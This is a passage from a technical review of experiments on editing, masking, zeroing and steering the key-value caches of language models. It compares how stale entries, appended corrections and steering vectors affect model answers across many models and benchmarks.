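| Field inside transplanted user memory | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.55 |

Li accepts that the lookup result limits the claim, because the field matters when the answer is almost a copy of it. Mistral's 13.7% is a small share but well over 1%. The last row is the hardest to reconcile with the headline, because the field alone produced more than half of the switch (0.55). "Transplanted" means that the model processed a block of text separately and someone then moved its entries into the prompt. Li presents the 0.55 as a repetition of the original finding, because recovery rose to 0.84 when the model recomputed sixteen downstream tokens and to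 0.94 when it recomputed all of them.

The transplant alone doesn't explain this, since a field inside a transplanted skill recovered only about 0.05. The memory's position might explain it. In Li's memory design, the user's profile comes directly before the question, and the model processes it without access to the rest of the prompt, which leaves little text in which a conclusion could accumulate. Model size might also explain it, since the 70-billion-parameter model is far larger than the others. No experiment separated the two explanations.

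An independent study supports the distinction between looking up a fact and deriving something from it. Mao, Mackey and Lin (2026), in *Contiguity, Not Importance*, inserted short invented records into about 5,000 tokens of text from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. In the direct version, a record stated a value, the edit changed that value, and the question asked for it. In the derived version, the record gave the alias of an item, and a small table after it listed a value for each alias:

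- X uses alias A.
- A has value 4471. B has value 8730.

The edit changed the alias from A to B, so the correct answer changed from 4471 to 8730, although the table stayed the same. Mao and colleagues refreshed the edited tokens and 32 later positions. When they chose the 32 at random, recovery was still 0.98 to 1.00 in the direct version, but in the derived version it was 0.078 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.004 in both Qwen3-8B and Mistral 7B.

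The model processed the question after the edit in both versions. In the derived version, the cache contained everything needed for the right answer, with the new alias in one line and both values in the next. The model still answered from the old alias, because it had processed the table while that alias was visible. This replicates Li's main result with a different task, different software and a question the model read only after the edit.

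The direct version also suggests why Li's lookup tasks gave only 0.25 to 0.63. In Li's design, everything after the field is stale, which can include the request, while Mao and colleagues had the model process the question afresh. Feng and Steinhardt's models also answered a question that came after the edit, and the answer depended only on the edited country. The size of a field's contribution therefore depends on how much of the work on later tokens the model has done before the edit.

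Mao and colleagues showed this by moving the table at least 250 tokens away from the alias. They then copied single positions from a clean prefill and measured the effects. Of the positive effects, 61% to 71% were in the table's block, and at most 3% remained in the block with the edited alias.

### What is read and which source wins

In a field-only cache, the field holds "shipped" while the downstream entries reflect "pending", a contradiction that ordinary text does not produce. Low recovery means that the downstream entries outweigh the field when the two conflict. The final token may still use the field when they agree.

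Suppose the field and the downstream entries contribute additively to the margin, with 1 nat from the field and 9 from the downstream entries. Changing the field alone then recovers 10%, which is exactly its share. Suppose instead that the final token uses a stored conclusion when there is one and reads the field only when there is none. Changing the field then recovers 0% and changing the downstream entries recovers 100%, even though the field could support the right answer by itself if the downstream entries held no conclusion. Li's two swaps therefore can't distinguish a field that serves as a backup from one that the model never reads.

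Telling these cases apart requires removing one source without putting a contradictory one in its place. One of Li's tests avoids a contradiction by replacing all downstream entries with those from a different prompt that leads to the same action. The decision moved by only 2% to 4% of the usual difference, so the other prompt's details hardly mattered beyond its conclusion. But because the field and the downstream entries favoured the same action, this test can't show how much the field contributed.

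Unedited prompts provide some indirect evidence. Li placed a user's profile either early in the prompt or just before the question, and had Qwen3-4B process the whole text normally and reason before answering. Placement made no difference with a 2,000-token profile, but early placement raised accuracy by 9 percentage points with a 16,000-token profile and by 16 points with a 32,000-token one. Li attributes this to the model's processing of the text between the profile and the question. No entry was out of date, so the benefit cannot come from the model favoring one source over another that conflicts with it. Early placement also puts the profile farther from the question, though one might expect that to lower accuracy.

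Li's figures are therefore good evidence that the old conclusion usually remains when someone updates a single stored fact. They are less reliable as an estimate of how much the model reads the field in normal use.

### Copying an entry and recomputing it

Copying entries from a clean run at the eight positions recovered 0.74 to 0.79 of the decision. Mao and colleagues tested what happens when the model recomputes the entries at such positions itself. They ranked positions by the effect of copying, as Li had done, and took the top eight for each prompt.

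| Model | Top eight copied from a clean prefill | Same eight recomputed in the stale cache |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.918 | 0.209 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.952 | 0.011 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.969 | 0.008 |

Recomputation did worse on every prompt. The model had computed the copied entries among correct neighbours, so they could bring in information from positions outside the eight. A recomputed entry is built from the stale entries around it and inherits their errors. Li's result thus shows that eight positions are enough to deliver the conclusion to the final token, but not that they can work out the conclusion without the others. This fits Li's own attempts at selective recomputation, where about four positions were enough in Qwen3-8B but more than 64 were needed in Qwen3-4B.

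Recomputing an unbroken stretch of text worked much better. When Mao and colleagues recomputed the 32 tokens directly after the edit, recovery was 0.94 to 1.01, because the stretch usually covered the whole table and the model could rebuild each entry from corrected ones before it. A stretch of eight tokens recovered 0.11 at most. When the table was 250 or more tokens away, the 32 tokens after the edit did not reach it, and recovery fell to 0.01–0.09. Recomputing a stretch on the distant table recovered only 0.43 in Llama and 0.60 to 0.64 in Mistral, but about 0.90 in Qwen3-8B.

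These experiments also raise doubts about how widely the emphasis on punctuation applies. Recomputing the 32 delimiter tokens nearest to the edit recovered 0.126 in Llama and about 0.01 in the other two models. That alone would not refute Li, since recomputing scattered positions works poorly wherever the conclusion is stored. But when Mao and colleagues copied entries in their development prompts, content words accounted for most of the positive effect. The conclusion may be concentrated at the ends of rules in a prompt with a long policy, but it is apparently stored on the rows in a short table.

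Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Budgeted KV-Cache Repair for Evolving Contexts*, found the same advantage for unbroken stretches when they deleted text instead of replacing it. Their prompts contained two facts under the same key, so deleting one changed the list of values the model should return. They scored the later tokens by relevance to the question and recomputed 2% of them. Choosing unbroken stretches instead of the highest-scoring single tokens, with the same scores and the same number of tokens, raised accuracy by over 80 percentage points in Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.3 70B.

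### Direct answers and written reasoning

All of the field-only failures above occurred when the model had to answer immediately. When Li let Qwen3-8B reason in writing first, the probability of the correct action after the same edit rose from 0.00 to 1.00.

A direct answer depends on the state of the final prompt token, which draws most of its information from stale entries. Written reasoning adds many tokens after the edit, and each of them can attend to the corrected field. Once the model has written out the new value, that word has its own cache entries, and later tokens can combine the value with the rule. The old entries remain in the cache, but the model can now also use the newer derivation.

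This takes extra work, as a recorded example with the account-role prompt shows. After a clean prefill, Qwen3-8B wrote 249 tokens of reasoning and correctly escalated the case. With the stale cache, it wrote 269 tokens and went ahead as if the account still belonged to a verified administrator. Correcting only the field avoided recomputing the prompt, and the model escalated the case again, but it wrote 926 tokens of reasoning first, nearly four times as many as after the clean prefill.

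Li found the same pattern for facts in user memory. In Llama 3.1 70B, the field-only edit recovered 0.55 with direct answers and about 0.98 with written reasoning, and recomputing more tokens did not improve on this. In the Qwen3 models, the edit's success with reasoning rose from 0.92 at 1.7 billion parameters to 0.99 at 4 billion and 1.00 at 14 billion. In Llama 3.1 8B, reasoning was not always enough, and an appended correction worked significantly better than the field edit.

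### Appending a correction

Instead of changing the field, an experimenter can leave all stored entries as they are and add a line near the end of the prompt. Li's version states that the account role has just changed to "suspended_user" and that this overrides any earlier value. The model creates new entries as it processes this line and the text after it, and the final token reads the new value from these nearby entries. Li compared this method with others on eight tasks, having Qwen3-8B answer directly.

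| Method | Share of the prompt computed again | Probability of the correct action |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse the stale cache | 0% | 0.00 |
| Correct the field only | 0.6% | 0.00 |
| Recompute the positions whose entries changed most | 14.5% | 0.13 |
| Append a correction | 12.0% | 1.00 |
| Correct the field and append a correction | 12.6% | 1.00 |
| Full prefill | 100% | 1.00 |

The wording of the line made little difference as long as it included the new value. A bare restatement worked about as well as an explicit override. Telling the model to disregard its earlier conclusion and re-evaluate lowered the probability of the safe action to 0.81. In a test with a real policy for a retail assistant, appending the line was not enough in one case, where the field lay deep inside a long policy and changing it had to reverse the decision. Li had to correct the field as well.

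Li also changed a field on each of 28 turns, appending a correction each time and never recomputing the older entries. The model's output scores stayed close to those from a full prefill of the same text, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.987 and no decline over the 28 turns, so the stale entries did little additional harm. But even with a full prefill, the model chose the correct action only 52% to 82% of the time, so accumulating corrections can lead a model to the wrong action even when its cache is up to date.

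Shepard (2026), in *What It Costs to Compose, Rebuild, and Correct Precomputed Memory*, found much lower success rates for appended corrections. Each test combined a 6,000-token text containing one outdated fact with a one-sentence update, and asked a question that required two facts. Shepard kept only questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly from the corrected text and incorrectly from the old one. A single realistic correction led to the right answer in about 34% of cases, with almost no difference between pasting it in as text and adding it to the cache as entries the model had computed with the old text in view. When the correction was one of 512 updates, pasting them all in succeeded in only 9% of cases.

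The model often favored the old fact even when it read all of the text afresh, so this can happen without a stale cache. Correcting outdated answers can also disrupt others that were previously complete, according to *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026), which compares updating methods that include masking old records.

In Shepard's tests, success depended most on whether the correction repeated the question. Corrections that did so succeeded in about 93% of cases, compared with 44% for the bare revised fact and 11% for a labelled value with no further context. Li's line uses the same words for the field as the rule does, which may partly explain why it worked so well. The model did not appear to check whether such a correction was true. When Shepard repeated the question and supplied a false value of the right type, the model adopted it in 88% of cases.

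## Hiding, zeroing and deleting stored entries

Instead of correcting an outdated entry, a researcher can mask, zero or delete it. These methods give different results even within a single attention head. Masking sets the entry's attention score to minus infinity and leaves the cache unchanged. Zeroing overwrites the stored key, value or both with zeros. Deletion removes the entry from the cache.

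### Removing one entry from one head

Suppose a later token's query gives scores of 2, 1 and 0 to three stored entries, whose values are the single numbers 1, 0 and −1. Softmax turns the scores into weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, so the head's output is 0.665 − 0.090 = 0.575. The table shows the output after each way of removing the first entry.

| Edit to the first entry | Scores | Weights | Values | Output |
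|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.575 |
| Mask or deletion | −∞, 1, 0 | 0, 0.731, 0.269 | 1, 0, −1 | −0.269 |
| Zero key | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 1, 0, −1 | 0.000 |
| Zero value | 2, 1, 0 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0, 0, −1 | −0.090 |
| Zero key and value | 0, 1, 0 | 0.212, 0.576, 0.212 | 0, 0, −1 | −0.212 |

Only masking and deletion give the output that the head would produce from the other two entries alone. A zero key has a score of 0 with every query, but that score still gives the entry a positive weight, so its value still reaches the output. If the entry's original score was negative, zeroing the key increases its weight. Zeroing the value leaves all the weights unchanged, so the entry still takes two thirds of the attention and the other entries contribute less than they would under a mask.

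The effect of a mask follows from quantities the head has already computed. Let o be the head's output, and let aᵢ and vᵢ be the weight and value of entry i. Without that entry, the other weights add up to 1 − aᵢ, and softmax rescales them to add up to 1:

o₋ᵢ = (o − aᵢvᵢ) / (1 − aᵢ)

In the example, this is (0.575 − 0.665) / 0.335 = −0.269. Subtracting it from o gives the change that the entry makes:

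o − o₋ᵢ = aᵢ(vᵢ − o) / (1 − aᵢ)

Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction*, use this formula to decide which entries a model can discard when memory is short. They point out that attention weight alone doesn't measure an entry's effect, because removing an entry changes the head's output little if the entry's value is close to that output.

The weights also depend on the query, so an entry can have no effect on one later token and a large effect on another. Bilal and colleagues limited the cache of Mistral 7B to 128 tokens and compared ways of choosing which tokens to keep. The model scored 35.87 on LongBench when they chose using queries from the end of the prompt, 39.81 with queries from a short trial answer, and 40.28 with queries from several trial answers. With the full cache, it scored 42.51.

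The formula covers one entry at a time, so it understates the combined effect of duplicate entries, as in the OR gate described earlier. Suppose two entries each have a weight of 0.45 and a value of 1, and a third has a weight of 0.1 and a value of 0. The output is 0.9. Masking one of the first two lowers it only to 0.82, but masking both lowers it to 0.

### Zeroing keys and values in nine models

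*Positions Are Not Facts* reports a test of zeroing on 400 groups of histories. In each history, an early record gave a value, and a later record either confirmed or replaced it. The experimenters zeroed the keys, the values or both at the early record, and did the same to an unrelated passage of equal length. They measured the correct answer's margin over the alternative. Each effect below is the change in that margin when the early value was out of date minus the change when it still held, after subtracting the effect of editing the unrelated passage.

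A useful edit must also leave other answers intact. The experimenters therefore measured how the edit changed accuracy on confirmed values and on unrelated questions, and required the 95% interval for each change to exclude a loss of more than 3 percentage points.

| Model | Keys (nats) | Values (nats) | Both (nats) | Edits that kept other answers intact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.60 | 1.79 | 2.25 | None |
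| Qwen3-8B | 1.89 | 2.86 | 1.88 | Values |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.91 | 2.74 | 2.60 | None |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.34 | 2.69 | 3.18 | None |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.61 | 2.06 | 1.55 | None |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 1.80 | 1.24 | 1.82 | All three |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.76 | 2.04 | 2.56 | Values |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 0.58 (unclear) | 0.00 (unclear) | 0.51 (unclear) | Values |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.95 (unclear) | −2.09 | 0.54 (unclear) | None |

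"Unclear" marks effects whose interval includes zero. Seven models had positive effects for all three edits, but no edit both raised the margin and kept other answers intact in every model. Zeroing the values had a negative effect in Gemma 4 31B, meaning it favoured the correct answer less when the old value was out of date than when it was still current. Masking the record was more consistent than zeroing, with effects of 1.98 to 2.47 nats in the first four models.

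Zeroing only the keys did the most damage in Llama 3.1 8B. At the lower ends of the intervals, accuracy fell by 44 points on confirmed values and 60 on unrelated questions. When the experimenters also zeroed the stored values, the lower end for confirmed values was a loss of only 6 points, and accuracy on unrelated questions rose. The single-head example suggests an explanation, which the study did not test. Tokens with zero keys can draw attention from queries that would otherwise have ignored them. That attention brings the old record into unrelated computations if the stored values are intact, but adds nothing if they are also zero.

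Despite its good result, Qwen3.8-27B may still have had access to the old record. Only 16 of its 64 layers keep a separate entry for each token. The other 48 carry forward a running summary of the text, which masking and zeroing don't affect.

### A larger margin and a worse answer

These effects are margins between two supplied answers, and a margin can improve while the model's own answer gets worse. *Positions Are Not Facts* shows this with histories in which an early record is, for example, "Duration = 12 hours" and a later one gives the duration as 18 but refers to the earlier record for the unit, so the correct answer is 18 hours. In 60 such histories, the experimenters masked the whole early record and, as a control, an equal number of tokens in a neutral note.

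Masking the record raised the margin of the new quantity over the old one in all eight models, by 7.1 to 22.8 nats compared with the control. But six of the eight models gave fewer complete answers. An answer counted as complete if it had the right number, unit and format and the model stopped by itself afterwards.

| Model | Full access | Whole record masked | Only the old number masked | Main failure with the whole record masked |
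|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 60 | 23 | 60 | Missing or generic unit |
| Qwen3-8B | 59 | 44 | 60 | Missing or generic unit |
| Qwen3-32B | 60 | 36 | 60 | Missing or generic unit |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 60 | 60 | 60 | None |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 55 | 60 | Wrong unit |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 59 | 60 | 60 | None |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 60 | 3 | 60 | Did not stop |
| Gemma 4 31B | 60 | 0 | 60 | Did not stop |

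The two Gemma models reached the 256-token limit in 117 of 120 answers. In 103 of these, they first gave the complete, correct quantity, usually within about a dozen tokens. They then continued with phrases such as "Wait" or "re-read" and often noted that the earlier unit was missing. They never gave a different answer in these 103 cases.

The margin could not register the missing units because both candidates contained the unit. If the mask makes "hours" less likely, the log probabilities of "18 hours" and "12 hours" both fall, and most of this change cancels in the difference:

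change in margin = fall in log probability of the old answer − fall in log probability of the new answer

If the log probability of the old answer falls by 12 nats and that of the new, correct answer falls by 2, the margin between them rises by 10 nats even though the correct answer has become about seven times less likely. The results roughly followed this pattern. The average log probability of the correct answer fell in seven of the eight models, and that of the old answer fell further in all eight. In all 198 cases where masking stopped a model from producing its complete answer, the model still gave the new quantity a higher probability than the old one.

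The fall in the correct answer's log probability was a better warning, but only for some errors. With a threshold chosen on the other seven models, it flagged 86 of the 95 answers with a missing or wrong unit. It flagged only one of the 103 answers in which Gemma was right but did not stop, because the scored text did not include the token that ends a turn. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the mask made the correct quantity more likely in 56 of 60 cases. The same threshold also flagged 115 of the 280 answers that remained complete.

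Masking only the old number avoided the problem, and all eight models then gave 60 complete answers. Including the unit in the later record also avoided it. However, with the number masked, no model answered more than 32 of the 120 questions about the earlier value, whereas every model answered all of them with full access. Qwen3.8-27B and Llama 3.1 70B may have succeeded with the whole record masked partly because each attribute always had the same unit, which a model could have guessed.

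A similar gap appeared with excerpts from five books. Masking the earlier excerpt raised Qwen3-4B's score from 76 to 102 out of 116 when it chose between two supplied answers about the current state of a story. When Qwen3-32B wrote its own answers, masking reduced the number that included all the requested details from 51 to 42 out of 92, but hardly changed agreement with short reference answers. Two smaller models showed no clear loss of detail.

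### Separating the record from what later entries retain

A mask applied after prefill stops later tokens from reading a record directly, but the entries after that record still reflect it. To separate direct reading from this indirect route, the experimenters adapted 600 histories from MQuAKE, a collection of questions that require a chain of two to four facts. One history states that Mike Mignola created Abe Sapien and works for Dark Horse Comics, and that Andrew Stanton works for Pixar. An update then makes Stanton the creator. The answer to "Who employs the creator of Abe Sapien?" is now Pixar, but it is Dark Horse Comics if the question is about the earlier records.

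The experimenters first masked the old creator record, then made one further change at a time. For rebuilding, they recomputed all entries after the first masked record, keeping the old records hidden and every token in its original position. For compaction, they removed the masked entries and rotated the later keys to close the gap, but did not recompute the contents of the later entries. In a separate condition, they deleted the old text and reran prefill on the rest, which changed both positions and contents.

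| Question and model | Full access | Masked | Masked and rebuilt | Masked and compacted | Text deleted, prefill repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical, Qwen3-4B | 88.2% | 74.0% | 32.7% | 74.0% | 33.5% |
| Historical, Llama 3.2 3B | 85.8% | 80.2% | 60.3% | 81.3% | 60.0% |
| Historical, Qwen3-32B | 97.0% | 82.3% | 44.8% | 82.2% | 41.3% |
| Current, Qwen3-4B | 82.5% | 86.3% | 93.7% | 84.8% | 91.5% |
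| Current, Llama 3.2 3B | 46.0% | 66.3% | 69.7% | 66.8% | 72.2% |
| Current, Qwen3-32B | 82.0% | 84.2% | 95.7% | 82.5% | 95.0% |

Masking stops the model from reading the old records directly, and it lowered scores on historical questions by 6 to 15 points compared with full access. Rebuilding lowered them by a further 19.8 to 41.3 points. The visible text and all positions are the same under masking and rebuilding, so this further drop is due to the contents of the later entries. Compaction differs from masking only in the positions, and scores under the two differed by only −0.2 to +1.2 points, with every interval including zero. With the old records hidden, the models answered many historical questions with the help of information retained in later entries.

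The same retained information interfered with questions about the present. Rebuilding the cache by repeating the prefill raised accuracy on these questions by 7.3 points in Qwen3-4B and 11.5 in Qwen3-32B. The gain of 3.3 points in Llama 3.2 3B could be due to chance. Using the full cache for historical questions and the rebuilt cache for the others scored 4.5 to 6.6 points higher than the best single method. However, a system would have to store both caches and recognise which type of question it was answering.

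The wrong answers suggest what the later entries held. With the old text deleted and prefill repeated, Qwen3-4B answered 244 of the 600 historical questions with the current value, compared with 61 under the mask and 12 with full access. Entries that the model computes for an update while the old record is visible may mark the new fact as a replacement. Without the old record, the model has no sign that there was ever an earlier value.

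However, the later entries rarely supplied a hidden name. In 520 histories, the old answer still appeared in the visible text, and these histories accounted for almost all the loss on historical questions from repeating prefill. In the other 80, the answer appeared only in a masked record. For these, Qwen3-4B answered 5 historical questions correctly under the mask, Llama 3.2 3B answered 20 and Qwen3-32B answered 9, about as many as when the text was removed entirely. In this task, the retained information mostly helped models choose among names they could still read.

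The experimenters also tried replacing only 30% of the later entries with rebuilt ones. Replacing the first 30% after the old record left Qwen3-4B's historical accuracy at 75.2%, while replacing a random 30% lowered it to 67.2% and replacing the 30% that had changed most lowered it to 56.7%. So the first entries after the old record were not the important ones here, perhaps because the updates come at the end of these histories. In the experiments by Mao and colleagues, recomputing the text directly after an edit did work best, because the table was usually there.

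Later entries could also preserve a unit. Qwen3-32B gave the complete quantity in 36 of 60 cases with the old record masked and in 40 after compaction, but in only 3 when the experimenters deleted the record's text and reran prefill.

In another task, the outdated conclusion was written in the text itself. Each of 50 histories included a note giving a delivery route based on the old zone, then changed the zone. Llama 3.1 70B gave the new route in 18 cases with full access, in 46 with the old zone masked, and in all 50 with the note masked too. When a neutral note replaced the old route, the model answered 49 cases correctly with full access. Four other models made no errors under any condition.

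### Old records that other questions need

A record that is out of date for one question can still be needed for another. In BABILong, a test that embeds simulated movements of people and objects in long book passages, the experimenters masked every movement except each person's latest. If someone puts down an object and then walks away, the earlier movement still shows where the object was left. At about 32,000 tokens, this mask lowered the number of correct answers about earlier object locations from 33 to 16 out of 100 in Qwen3-4B, from 25 to 6 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 40 to 15 in Qwen3-32B. A more selective mask that spared the movements needed to trace objects left 31, 22 and 39 correct, respectively.

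The difference was larger for questions about the revision histories of Wikipedia articles. Masking every earlier version reduced the share of complete answers from 68% to 14% in Qwen3.8-27B and from 55% to 10% in Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Masking only the passages that later revisions had changed left the shares at 66% and 52%. Nearly all of the 853 questions concerned past versions or changes between versions, so the experiment barely tested questions about the current text.

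Even for current questions, the effect of masking depended on the errors a model made without it. In two long histories with thousands of numbered facts and many updates, masking the replaced facts lowered Qwen3.8-27B's complete answers from 336 to 300 out of 373 but raised Gemma 4 26B-A4B's from 110 to 185. With full access, Gemma had often answered with the old fact, and the mask corrected many of these errors. Qwen had rarely made this error. It lost 43 complete answers under the mask, 37 of them because it kept rechecking records until it reached the limit of 1,024 tokens. In 27 of those 37 cases, it had already mentioned the right answer. Repeating prefill without the old facts gave 355 complete answers in Qwen and 266 in Gemma, more than either full access or masking.

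The masked facts also left more specific traces here than in the MQuAKE histories. In 96 of the 373 questions, Gemma's response cited a masked fact by its number, subject and old value, compared with 242 with full access and none after repeated prefill. At least some of these details probably came from the later entries. In Qwen3.8-27B, the count fell from 297 with full access to 148 with masking, but the model's running summaries could also have supplied the details.

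### Answers from a source that is gone

Cai and Cai (2026), in *Compute Globally, Materialize Locally*, looked for the same kind of trace in a history where one event states that register S is online and a later event states only that register M mirrors S. After prefill, they dropped the first event's entries from the cache, kept the second's, and asked the model for the state of M. They then repeated the test with S offline. The retained tokens and their positions were the same in both runs, so any difference in the answers had to come from the contents of the retained entries.

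When Qwen3-8B's answers differed between paired runs, they followed the omitted value in 99 pairs and went the opposite way in none. In a repetition with 256 pairs, the counts were 130 and 0. The answers differed in only about half of those 256 pairs, so the result shows that the information can survive, but not that it usually does. Under somewhat different conditions, the counts were 90 and 1 for Ministral-3-8B, and 80 and 0 for Gemma-4-12B. When a later event explicitly updated the value, the model followed the update in all 96 tests.

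The models' accuracy depended heavily on how the retained event was worded. Cai and Cai tried sixteen wordings, and the models understood them almost perfectly when they could read the source. With the source removed, Qwen3-8B answered 94% of cases correctly when the wording was that a flag "was made consistent with" a check result, but only 52% when it was that the flag "was written from" the result. Guessing would give 50%. No single wording worked well in all three models.

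The wording affected whether the model used the information, but the entries held it either way. In the test, two registers had opposite states and the later event named one of them at random, so the event's entry could reveal the right state only if the model had combined the event with its source. A linear probe read the state from the stored values with at least 99% accuracy under every wording, compared with at most 63% on the token just before the event.

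The model's ability to use the omitted value also fell sharply as the number of possible values grew.

| Omitted value | Correct answers by Qwen3-8B | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| One of two states | 93.4% | 50% |
| One of four states | 22.3% | 25% |
| One of eight states | 15.6% | 12.5% |
| Three-digit number | 0 of 192 | – |

Probes recovered the four-way and eight-way values almost perfectly. They also correctly classified whether a three-digit number exceeded 500 in 93% to 97% of cases, while the models themselves answered that question correctly only 42% to 59% of the time. An unrelated event later in the history also contained the value, so the information had spread beyond the event that referred to the source. The limit on what the model could use is consistent with the MQuAKE results, where models could often distinguish an old fact from a new one but could rarely produce a name that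 was no longer visible.

In a longer chain, a third event stated that register T mirrors M. When the cache held the events for both M and T, Gemma-4-12B's answers about T followed the omitted value in 41 pairs and went the other way in none. When it held only T's event, the counts were 2 and 0, so T's event seems to have served mainly as a pointer to M's event. The pattern was weaker in Ministral-3-8B, where the counts with T's event alone were 33 and 16.

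An instruction could make Qwen3-8B store a conclusion more usefully. Adding an event that read "determine the verdict now and record it here", without naming the verdict, raised the share of answers that followed the omitted source from 6% to 51%. Only writing the value out as text worked in every recent model. In 1,269 cases from real conversations, later turns that merely touched on the topic contained no detectable trace of a withheld answer.

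### When a mask has no effect

If masking an entry leaves the answer unchanged, that doesn't show the entry was irrelevant. In the register example, the answer about M depends on the event that set S, but masking that event after prefill comes too late, as Li's edits to a stored field often did. To find out whether an entry mattered during prefill, an experimenter has to hide it while the model processes the later text, as in the rebuilding test.

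A plain-text copy of the information can also hide the dependence. Cai and Cai analysed 247 runs in which Qwen3-8B used search tools to answer questions and wrote notes along the way. After they removed the entries for the search result where the answer first appeared, the model could still give the answer in 242 runs. In 232, the answer also appeared elsewhere in the text. Traces in the cache added only 1.35 nats to the log odds of the correct answer, compared with 32.3 for the search result itself.

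The result was different for facts that the model had read but not written down. Removing the retrieved documents then worsened the model's predictions by 22 nats. The model's attention to the documents while writing did not identify the passages it would need, and keeping the 10% with the most attention was no better than keeping a random 10%. Attention from the later question did identify them, but a system that must free memory before the question arrives cannot use it.

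## Adding steering vectors to stored keys and values

In cache steering, an experimenter adds a fixed vector to stored keys or values after prefill to push the coming text toward some behaviour. Swaps and masks, by contrast, work with information that the model computed itself. Belitsky and colleagues introduced cache steering to make small models reason through a problem before answering, without retraining them or rewording the question.

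### From worked examples to a vector

They started from pairs of prompts. Both prompts in a pair contain the same solved examples, usually five or ten, followed by the same new question. In the positive prompt, the solved examples include reasoning steps, which GPT-4o wrote from each question and its correct answer. In the negative prompt, they give only the final answers. The model processes both prompts, and the experimenters save the key and value of the last prompt token, often the line break after the word "assistant". They subtract the negative from the positive and average over N pairs, separately for each layer and key-value head:

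Sᵏ = (1/N) Σ (k⁺ − k⁻)

Sᵛ = (1/N) Σ (v⁺ − v⁻)

To steer the answer to a new question, they run prefill as usual and then change the entry of the last prompt token once, at every layer:

K* = K + cᵏ · Sᵏ

V* = V + cᵛ · Sᵛ

The coefficients cᵏ and cᵛ set the strength of the edit. An edit after prefill comes too late to affect the first word of the reply, so Belitsky and colleagues append a neutral token, such as a newline, to read the edited entry. The model then produces the first word from this token. They found that the edit usually worked best on the same kind of token the vector came from.

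If a later token gives the edited position an attention weight of a, the value edit adds a · cᵛ · Sᵛ to that head's output. With a weight of 0.1 and a coefficient of 6, for example, the output moves by only 0.6 times the average difference. This dilution may be why Belitsky and colleagues needed value coefficients as high as 10. Adding one vector to the values at every position instead shifts the output by the whole vector, whatever the attention pattern, because the weights add up to 1. *DISCO* (Torop, Masoomi and colleagues, 2025) and *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) both derive this result.

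### Accuracy, length and form

Belitsky and colleagues tested six models, with 360 million to 8 billion parameters, on science questions (ARC-Challenge), everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA), physical common sense (PIQA) and school mathematics (GSM8K). The table shows how many models became more accurate, first when they always chose the most likely next token and then when they sampled. The lengths are averages over the six models.

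| Test | Improved, most likely token | Improved, sampling | Reply length, unsteered and steered (tokens) | Value coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 6 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 121, 304 | 6–10 |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 65, 299 | 4–10 |
| PIQA | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 | 119, 364 | 6–10 |
| GSM8K | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 174, 181 | 1–3 |

Llama-3.2-3B gained the most, rising from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge. On GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B fell from 76.3% to 75.8%. Belitsky and colleagues suggest that the models already reason in writing on GSM8K, since their training probably included it. The reply lengths fit this explanation, but the steering was also much weaker on GSM8K.

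Steering thus changed the form of the replies more reliably than their correctness. One multiple-choice question was about how Mary Anderson's windshield wiper helped people. Without steering, Llama-3.2-1B correctly answered that the wiper made driving safer in bad weather. With steering, it wrote several paragraphs about the time drivers lost stopping and starting, and chose the option that wipers kept people from driving too fast.

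Adding "Let's think step by step" to the prompt worked about as well as cache steering. Cache steering scored higher in 13 of the 24 combinations of model and test, but in only two of the six on GSM8K. With Llama 3.1 70B, steering raised accuracy on part of the MATH benchmark from 66.2% to 73.6%, whereas the added sentence lowered it to 62.7%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, both raised the model's accuracy from 40.4% to 45.0%.

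Some of the smaller gains are hard to distinguish from the effects of changing the settings. In the main results, Llama-3.2-1B gained 1.4 points on ARC-Challenge, from 53.7% to 55.0%. When Belitsky and colleagues varied the number of prompt pairs for the same model and test, accuracy ranged from 53.1% to 55.7%. When they varied the number of solved examples, it ranged from 52.4% to 55.8%. Value coefficients above 8 lowered accuracy to below 52%. They call the method robust, and none of these settings made accuracy collapse, but several left the model less accurate than it was without steering.

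A smaller experiment gives better evidence that the direction of the vector matters. Belitsky and colleagues wrote reasoning for 20 questions in five different styles, made one vector per style, and used each to steer the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 on 20 new questions. The intended structure appeared in 95% of replies for both numbered steps and chains of cause and effect, 90% for analogies, 35% for a strategy followed by its execution, and 15% for deductions with bracketed premises. All the strategy replies opened with the word "Strategy:", but about half then repeated it in a loop. Belitsky and colleagues attribute the loops to steering too strongly, because they had not tuned the coefficients for each style.

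### One edit and repeated edits

In activation steering, the experimenter adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer for every new token, h* = h + c·s. Belitsky and colleagues expect these additions to build up. In their comparison, the one-time cache edit scored higher in 19 of the 24 combinations. But the two methods differed in more than timing. Activation steering changed one middle layer while cache steering changed all of them, and the search for good settings covered only three strengths of activation steering.

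A one-time edit also acts more than once, because every later token can read the edited entry at every layer. Ignoring the model's response to the change, the edit adds

Σ a · W_O · cᵛ · Sᵛ

to the residual stream of each new token, where the sum runs over all layers and heads and W_O is the matrix that converts a head's output into an addition to that stream. The attention weight a limits each contribution, and it may shrink as the reply grows and more entries compete for attention. The repeated "Strategy:" shows that this limit is not always enough to prevent oversteering.

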